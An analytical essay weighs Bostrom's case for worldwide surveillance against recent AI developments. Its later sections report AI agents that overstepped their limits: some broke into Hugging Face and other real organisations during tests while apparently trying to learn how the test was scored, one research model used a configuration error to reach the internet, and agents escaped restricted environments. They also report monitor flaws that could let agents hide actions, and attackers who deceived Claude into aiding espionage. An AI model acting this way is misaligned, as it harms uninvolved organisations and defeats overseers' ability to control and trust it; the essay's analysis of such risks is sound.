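It is already technically possible to search phone records for a suspect without revealing every number in them. In 2010, FBI agents looking for bank robbers in rural Arizona and Colorado obtained the records of about 150,000 phones that had been near the robberies, and searched them for a number that appeared at several of the sites. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to make this comparison on encrypted lists. Several agencies have to take part in the decryption, and they learn only the numbers that the lists have in common.

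The method suits a precise question, such as which phone was in all three places. It is much harder to write a precise rule for whether somebody's behaviour looks like preparation for mass murder. If five bodies must agree before the police can act, each can block an abuse but can also delay an urgent interception. Dividing control this way gives little protection if the same ruler appoints all five.

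Abuse by ordinary staff may be easier to control than abuse by a government. Medine reported that the board had seen no significant intentional misuse of the NSA's phone records, and that the programme's many breaches of the rules came from its size and complexity. NSA staff have misused other surveillance systems, however, sometimes to spy on their partners. Rules for junior officers would not have stopped the FBI's leadership from bugging Martin Luther King's hotel rooms in the 1960s, or the bureau from sending him an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself.

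Another proposal is to build the surveillance system but leave it switched off, or mostly unused, until a danger appears. People would keep most of their privacy until then. Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a bad government could turn the system on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle once it existed.

Standby also has a practical drawback. Engineers find most faults in a complicated system by using it, so if the Panopticon had never been run on eight billion people, nobody would know its real rate of false alarms until the emergency, when there would be no time to correct it. Regular trials would solve this, but they would require switching on the surveillance that standby is meant to avoid.

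### Why not wait?

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a specific danger to appear before building a worldwide surveillance system, they might be too late. The system would take many years to build and make reliable, and political agreement would take longer, but the warning might be very short. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result, and a blogger explaining a few days later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would then have hours or days to respond.

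He adds that waiting might not even reduce the risk of tyranny. A project begun in a calm period can include careful safeguards, and might make a rushed, more dangerous one unnecessary later. The NSA's collection of American phone records gives this some support. President Bush authorised it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Medine recounts that it ran on presidential orders until May 2006, when a secret court first approved it, and that the public learned of it only in 2013. A legislature that had debated the idea in 2000 would probably have imposed stricter limits.

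But a calm start is safer only if a crisis would otherwise be likely enough to produce something worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a carefully built system has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and a rushed one has a 20 per cent chance. If governments wait, the risk is 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that a crisis ever leads them to build the rushed system. Building the careful system now therefore reduces the risk of tyranny only if that chance is above 25 per cent. This calculation leaves out any protection from other disasters. The careful system could also become less careful later, under a different government or after a small attack.

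The timing argument's weakest point is that it requires no evidence of any particular danger. An unknown technology could always appear next week, so the same reasoning would have supported total surveillance in 1950 and will support it in 2100, however many safe years have passed. It would also support early preparation against other dangers that nobody can yet see, including a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. To decide which danger to prepare for, people need to estimate how likely each one is. Bostrom accepts that the case for surveillance depends on the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but he does not estimate that probability.

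Short warnings are also a problem for the Panopticon, because engineers cannot tell the software what to look for until they know what the dangerous technology is. They would then have to describe the new method to the system within hours, without real examples, and hope that it did not resemble something millions of people do every day. Air filters avoid this problem. Installing too many of them only wastes some money, but a government that builds the Panopticon too early may never give it up.

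## What AI systems in use have shown

AI is a potentially dangerous technology that is spreading while the controls on it are still weak. A few companies release stronger models every few months, others soon publish rough equivalents, and most of the rules are voluntary. No AI system has caused anything close to a catastrophe, but since late 2025 developers have reported that spies misused their models and that their own AI agents broke into real organisations during tests.

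### How far open models trail

The strongest AI models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar test results and counting the months between the two releases.

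Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the leading models by four months on average since January. The gap on its general index of ability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at computer attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of the same open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier. The newest figure, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

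| Source | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the lag was shrinking. The other figures are all well under a year and show no clear trend.

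AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attempt longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older, and a long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so the results don't show how either model would do against active defenders. AISI also warns that the results are not evidence about other fields, such as biology.

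The risk from open models can grow even if they stay equally far behind the best model. What a criminal can do with an open model depends on how capable it is, and that capability keeps rising.

Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses these options, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and anyone who had one could share it again. Bostrom makes a similar point about inventions in general, which he compares to balls that nobody can put back into an urn.

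Closed developers may also be helping their competitors unintentionally. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal "distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai trained it on their answers. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If this is true, the lag depends partly on how well closed developers can stop rivals from collecting their models' answers.

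### Spies, and companies that grade themselves

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

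Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 and banned the accounts. Nearly all the evidence comes from the company, and some outside security researchers complained that its report gave too little technical detail to check its claims. The campaign is still useful evidence of motive, because a state that can afford skilled hackers apparently thought an AI model was worth using.

If the attackers had used an equally capable open model, nobody could have banned their accounts. Such a model probably existed by June 2026, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's longer attacks, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two months after noticing the campaign. Misuse of open models is much less likely to appear in reports like Anthropic's, so nobody can tell from the published cases whether criminals prefer open or closed models.

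Developers also rate how dangerous their own models are. OpenAI's scale has two main levels, High and Critical. For computer attacks, Critical roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a new model as High in this field in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

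On biology, Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Help for well-resourced groups could matter more than help for beginners if making a weapon takes many difficult steps. The one large laboratory trial of beginners found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

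A company that rates its own model chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. It has a reason to rate the model low, because a high rating requires expensive safeguards, though it may also want a high rating because a frightening model sounds powerful. Independent testers support the general direction of the cyber ratings. AISI reported that two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

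### Keeping the strongest functions for vetted users

The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, and OpenAI gave the full functions to a small group of testers. Governments control access to radioactive sources in a similar way, and both controls can fail if someone lies about who they are. The spies in Anthropic's report, for example, told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing.

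Even perfect vetting would work only until open models caught up. Astra began reaching customers in September 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, one with similar abilities will arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. It describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar.

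The length of that period strongly affects how many systems attackers can still exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders repair 20 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. About 33 per cent would still be vulnerable after five months and 11 per cent after ten, so halving the period would triple the number left for attackers.

Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. So a software company that publishes a fix a week before users receive it may give criminals that week to exploit the flaw.

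Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive believes that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

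Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks after launch because of the risk of computer attacks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. This is a welcome sign that an open developer takes the danger seriously, but two weeks adds little to a lag of several months.

### Agents that broke into real organisations

The attackers in the Hugging Face case were OpenAI's own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computers when, between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face's real systems without authorisation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

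METR published an independent investigation in August, on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then checked its own records and announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI's agents also hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

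None of this meets Bostrom's standard for preventive policing. Some of the world's best-funded AI companies ran the agents on their own computers and had complete records, but they learned what had happened only days or months later. In the July case, the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

The 2026 incidents caused little harm by the standards of dangerous technologies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition of "loss of control" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The incidents don't meet that definition, because the developers were able to stop the agents. They are evidence that monitoring failed, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with agents that nobody could stop.

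### Motives outside the human range

These agents do not fit Bostrom's default condition, which assumes recognisably human motives. The break-in at Hugging Face happened even though nobody involved in the July test seems to have wanted to harm the company. The agents were not after money or revenge. METR identified their aim as understanding a test's scoring, which would be unlikely to lead a person to attack a company.

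Ordinary controls on motive work poorly on an AI agent. Prison cannot deter it, and background checks on OpenAI's staff would have found nothing, because the staff were not the problem. The share of people who would do such a thing is also no guide to how many agents would. If one person in a million is willing to commit some terrible act, a population of 700 million is needed to find 700 of them. Of 1,200 OpenAI agents, 700 took part. The comparison is loose because what they did was far less terrible, but it shows how quickly the number of willing actors can change when they are copies of the same system.

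Copies of an AI system are also likely to behave alike, which matters most for harm that requires many attackers. Suppose a disaster requires 500 attackers, and each of 1,000 actors has a one in 1,000 chance of joining. If they decide independently, about one will join on average, and the chance of reaching 500 is practically zero. If they all make the same choice, the chance of reaching 500 is one in 1,000. Human attackers can coordinate too, but they first have to find and trust each other, which took Aum Shinrikyo years.

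A defender of Bostrom's scheme could add machine goals to the list of motives, or count the break-ins as accidents because the people responsible did not want them. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems start coordinating in ways that nobody intended, from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. An adversarial system would adapt to any fixed cut-off, so he recommends that governments have plans they can escalate. The July break-in has some features of both kinds, because the coordination was unplanned but the agents were also working around the limits of the test.

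In some ways AI agents are easier to control than people. Developers can retrain them, switch them off and read their messages, which no police force can do with a human conspiracy. These advantages last only while the monitoring works. In October the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

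### Pauses and the race between companies

Several developers have slowed down voluntarily. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, barred the models from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

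These pauses had a real purpose and probably cost a lot of money. But a company with a four-month lead can pause for 11 days, less than a tenth of that lead, without much fear that a rival will overtake it. The pauses therefore don't show what a company would do if safety required a pause of a year.

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Fear of a less careful rival also drives Bostrom's Type-2a cases.

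How hard this is to fix depends on what each company wants. Suppose that slowing down is worth 10 to a company if its rival slows down too, and nothing if the rival carries on. Carrying on is worth 6 whatever the rival does. The company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the rival will. Inspectors could solve this problem by making each company confident about the other. But suppose that carrying on while the rival slows down is worth 12. The company then does better by carrying on whatever it expects, and only a penalty, or some reward for stopping, will change its mind. (All these values are invented.)

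Public statements suggest that the leading companies disagree about whether to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company risks little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everybody else, so letting evaluators in is better evidence of good faith than calling for a slowdown.

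On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help companies that would like to slow down if their rivals did too, provided the auditors publish enough for those rivals to trust. It does not bind Z.ai or the other Chinese companies that make many of the best open models. The Next Web reported in August that a separate White House scheme, which reviews some closed models for cyber risks, did not cover open models.

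The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These legal powers are much stronger than a voluntary accord, and they apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe. But an order to withdraw an open model would not delete the copies people already had. The law also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the research model was at that stage when it got onto the internet in September.

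### The United States and China

Governments face the same pressure as companies. On 25 September the White House announced regular talks with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. In a compromise of sorts, the American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

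The alert channel addresses the danger that AI agents from one country might get into the other's power grid or military networks, and that the other country's leaders might think an attack had begun. The agent incidents made this easier to imagine. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack had begun. The channel costs little, like the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow, but its usefulness depends on details that the governments have not published, including what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

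Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how anyone would check this, and footage of a missile silo would not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

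Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump may feel free to hold talks because he believes the United States is ahead. In that case, even talks could become harder if the American lead shrinks.

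Training the strongest AI models takes thousands of chips that few factories can make, so chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. A shared limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than a ban on dangerous software. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide limit on the computing power used in training, but they accept that better methods will let developers reach the same ability with less, so the limit would have to keep falling. The current American chip controls are instead meant to keep the United States ahead of China. They may delay the next Chinese model, but they do little about models that people have already downloaded.

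Whether this is already a Type-2a vulnerability depends on what the technology can do. The incentives are clear, because companies and governments openly say they are afraid of falling behind. But the definition also requires that powerful actors could devastate civilisation by using AI or losing control of it, and nothing so far demonstrates this.

### What light regulation might lead to

Barnett and Scher looked ahead from May 2025 and compared four futures. "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with few rules. In "US National Project" the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage" countries hold each other back by threatening to damage rival projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", the one they favour, governments build the Off Switch and eventually use it. They rated the risks in each:

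| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

They call the Light-Touch future "extremely unsafe" and have seen no credible account of how it could remain stable. They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies, so they think light regulation would either end in disaster or give way to something else.

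The ratings are the judgement of two people who already favoured one of the options, and the table gives no probabilities. Events since then support part of their forecast, but the catastrophic part remains untested. Developers have released highly capable open models, and the US government has taken more interest in AI, though mostly through promises and export controls.

The middle rows of the table show a trade-off. A government that takes over AI development, or threatens to sabotage its rivals, may keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it also makes war more likely. Measures against a Type-1 danger can therefore create a Type-2a danger. Only the Halt would avoid this trade-off, and states may never cooperate enough to build it.

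Chatbots have been in wide public use since the end of 2022 without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that these fears are exaggerated. Even with a yearly risk of 5 per cent, there would have been an 81 per cent chance of four years without a catastrophe. For most of that time the models were also much weaker than they are now, and the strongest ones still run on computers that their developers can switch off.
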